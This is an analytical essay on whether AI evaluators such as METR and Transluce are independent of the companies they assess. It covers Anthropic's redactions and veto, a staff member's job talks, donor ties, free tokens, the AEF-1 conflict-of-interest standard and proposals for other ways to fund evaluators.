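| Main conclusion | Risk was probably low, but Anthropic had not shown this adequately | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

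Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

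Anthropic did not use its veto. A veto can still influence a draft, because the reviewers know the company could block a report it finds intolerable. It also distorts the overall record unless evaluators can announce that a company blocked a report. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them severe, and the company blocks two of the severe ones. Readers then see one severe review out of eight, so the share of severe reviews falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, even if every published review is honest.

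The November assessment took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

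METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It put this information at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers. This is plausible, because the evidence concerned how, and how quickly, Anthropic improves its models. But the right to redact would also have let Anthropic hide embarrassing evidence, and outsiders have only METR's description to rely on.

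METR put the acceleration at roughly twofold but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

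### The job talks

Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one member of the November team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He cites the disclosure section of METR's assessment, so METR seems to have revealed the talks itself. METR also completed the checklist from AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote for their own profession, and answered "No" to whether anyone on the team worked for Anthropic at the same time. That answer was correct, since the person did not work there yet.

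By METR's own test, this was probably a material conflict. The team was small, and someone hoping for a job has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company. The redactions make the conflict more serious, because readers who cannot see the evidence behind the 80 percent figure have to rely on the team's judgement. If the data were public, other researchers could repeat the analysis, and the evaluator's job prospects would hardly matter.

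How much this should lower anyone's trust depends on what the person did, and Bak-Coleman doesn't say. METR could have moved them off the project when the talks began, or restricted them to work that colleagues could easily check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged a doubling likely, so one person's vote is unlikely to have decided the main estimate.

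### Criticism as evidence of independence

The natural defense of METR's independence is that it criticizes Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe, and found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little information about the risk, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It published this original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had been wrong.

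The November work contains a more pointed criticism. Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

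This is the best evidence of METR's independence, because it concerns whether Anthropic was candid with the public, and an evaluator eager to please the company could easily have left it out. Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it could have redacted the private figures as non-public information.

Still, in each of these reviews METR criticized the evidence and then agreed that the risk was low. Regulators and customers probably care more about the agreement than the criticism. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back might do this, but an honest one would too if the models it reviewed were poorly documented and not yet very dangerous. Readers can't tell from the published reviews which explanation is right.

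The alarming finding in November was not clearly against Anthropic's interests either. A company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its technology is improving twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR also has its own reasons to find AI progress alarming. Its mission is to warn about dangerous AI, and donors support it for that purpose, so it could have this bias even if it were quite independent of Anthropic.

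Cotra, who moved to METR from the field's largest funder, did not work on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She went further than her colleagues and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Her post is some evidence that METR's staff can disagree in public, but it isn't a second opinion on the redacted evidence.

A better check would be to have evaluators with different funders and friends examine the same unredacted material and write their conclusions before seeing METR's. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, so this seems feasible.

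### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, published the harshest criticism of METR in mid-September, before either of the autumn reports. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges assesses closeness by comparing METR to an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered conflicted, and it would also matter if the accountant's managers had such a history. METR's disclosure about its staff's friends does not meet this standard, because it gives no names and readers can't tell whether the people concerned worked on Anthropic. Gyges praises METR's candor but suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This proposal is sensible because the firm could see private details and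 would apply its own profession's rules, so nobody at METR would have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think.

Gyges is less persuasive about METR's money. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's list of supporters does not mention RAND or Coefficient, though it ends with "many others". If the $10 million was part of the $71 million METR announced in August, it made up about 14 percent of that total. That is worth disclosing, but it would not give Coefficient control of METR even if the suspicion were correct.

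The complaint about free tokens is stronger. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and thinks the ones METR receives are worth millions of dollars. METR can't spend them on salaries, but it would have to buy tokens if a company stopped supplying them. So the companies do support METR's work, and its refusal of their cash only limits how much support they give.

METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices in October. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about 880 for each evaluator. A team of six can investigate a few claims thoroughly, but it can't watch the whole company. This limits what METR can promise, though it has little to do with independence.

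Gyges's last objection is about power. Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, and Gyges calls the analogy a malicious lie because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The analogy is misleading on this point, but METR had earlier asked people not to think of its work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, and said that it had never meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. METR also has some leverage, because it could say so publicly if Anthropic threw it out after promising to let evaluators in.

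A month later, Anthropic set out its own conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions rule out the crudest conflicts but don't cover friendships, and evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices every day are likely to make more friends there. They will also learn more, which is why they are there, so METR can't avoid this conflict without giving up some of its access.

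### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism covers evaluators in general. His main target is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR. Another evaluator, Transluce, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum's open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on AI companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" and keep full editorial control. (A veto like the one Anthropic had in October is hard to reconcile with that condition.)

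In his first post, Bak-Coleman maps the connections among the Forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, a METR board member had been a founding advisor at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, had worked at OpenAI and Longview. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that judged those companies.

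The comparison works well as a point about appearances, and he says public legitimacy is much of his concern. It is weaker evidence about the evaluators' work, because people change jobs and share funders in almost any small specialty, and he does not identify an assessment that these ties made wrong. He also has an intellectual stake, since he calls warnings that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", while METR considers the danger real.

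People involved in the Forum responded by referring him to AEF-1, a standard the Forum had published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman's second post critiques the standard and complains that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the equivalent policy for medical journals fits on about one page.

The question in section 2.4(5) is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last week, or who has a job offer from it, can answer "no". *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before a paper's submission. Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR by September 2025, and METR credited him in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI among others. Under a 48-month rule, he would have to disclose his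 OpenAI job until about September 2029, but Bak-Coleman found that it did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

He is right about the checklist question, but Section 2.4 also contains a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A recent job at the company is plainly one of those, so the standard as a whole is better than its checklist. In practice, though, people tend to answer the questions they are asked. The checklist question did not require METR to disclose the November job talks, but METR disclosed them anyway.

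**Competitors.** Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar the company's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could in theory control a group that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the group disclosed OpenAI's shares under section 2.4(3). Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an evaluator in November 2026. He notes that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

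The Forum's newer letter partly closes this gap. It rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, whichever company the evaluators assess. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably still be allowed.

**Family and friends.** AEF-1's specific provisions cover shares held by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependents. Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues, and imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company. The specific provisions also would not have covered Holden Karnofsky's housemates who worked at OpenAI in 2017. Coefficient Giving's internal disclosure list, which includes close friends, is a better model for this part of the standard.

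An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get access to a company's models again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and no disclosure rule could, because almost every evaluator who hopes to return has the same conflict of interest. The conflict is more serious for METR than for a professor who studies one model and moves on. A company could remove much of the pressure by guaranteeing an evaluator access for, say, three years, whatever the findings of the first report.

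Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names SFF as a supporter, but readers have to learn elsewhere that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. A simple rule would require evaluators to state whether any donor who supplies more than 5 percent of their budget has invested in a company they assess. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that the public will judge the overall structure, not each donor's intentions. This is a fair prediction about public trust, but a good rule should still distinguish these donors from those who can profit personally.

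### Transluce's different policy

Transluce takes money that METR refuses. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept funding from AI companies and their employees, and it publishes the proportion of its funding that comes from them each year. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

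Readers learn far more from these figures than they would from a list of donors. If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce would lose almost a third of its revenue. Transluce also evaluates OpenAI's models, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, give it more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees do, so any bias could work against OpenAI too. Transluce addresses this by disclosing whether it has funding from the developer, immediate competitors or their employees when it reports findings on a particular system.

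In its policy, Transluce does not say whether the 32 percent came from one person or twenty, though losing a sole donor could do much more damage than losing one of twenty. It counts people as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so the figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic in June with valuable shares and donated in July.

Transluce's minimum recusal rule has the same weakness as AEF-1. It bars people from evaluating a company they work for or have a significant financial interest in, but not one they have just left. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model. Transluce may require additional recusals or scrutiny in some cases.

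METR's ban does more to prevent dependence, but Transluce gives readers better information about the dependence it has accepted. METR could easily publish similar percentages for donors who have invested in AI companies. Transluce would find it harder to adopt METR's ban, because it would have to replace 38 percent of its revenue.

### Who else could pay evaluators

Some evaluators think the companies should pay for the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation on the model of larger, well-established industries. Fees would make evaluators less dependent on philanthropists, many of whom have stakes in AI, but would also make the company under evaluation their customer.

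A common fund would weaken that tie. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. If five companies each contributed $20 million a year, a company angry about a report could withdraw only a fifth of the money, whereas under a direct contract it could withhold the whole fee. The fund would still need a board that the companies do not control. Otherwise, they could refuse to hire an evaluator whom all five disliked.

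The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* also addresses the choice of evaluator. Companies currently either evaluate their own models or select the outsiders who do it. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. If it also assigned them to companies, an evaluator would have less reason to please any particular company. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and if most of the experts came from the Forum's twelve members, the clearinghouse could end up with the same circle of people.

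Government money has no connection to a company's share price, and METR already receives some from Britain and the European Union. But governments have interests too. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it, and a new administration can cut the budget. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which makes the US government an unlikely source of stable funding for now.

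Insurers would have the most direct reason to want accurate reports. An insurer that covers an AI company's liabilities loses money if an evaluator overlooks a danger, and loses business if an evaluator exaggerates one and the premium becomes too high. That incentive could work well for losses from hacking or faulty products, but it would work badly for the disasters METR was set up to study, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. An insurer with $10 billion would bear at most 1 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it would have little financial reason to pay for research into losses beyond that.

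Under any of these arrangements, an evaluator would still need access to the company's data. Even if the company can't cut the evaluator's pay, it can decline to renew that access unless a law or a long contract prevents it.
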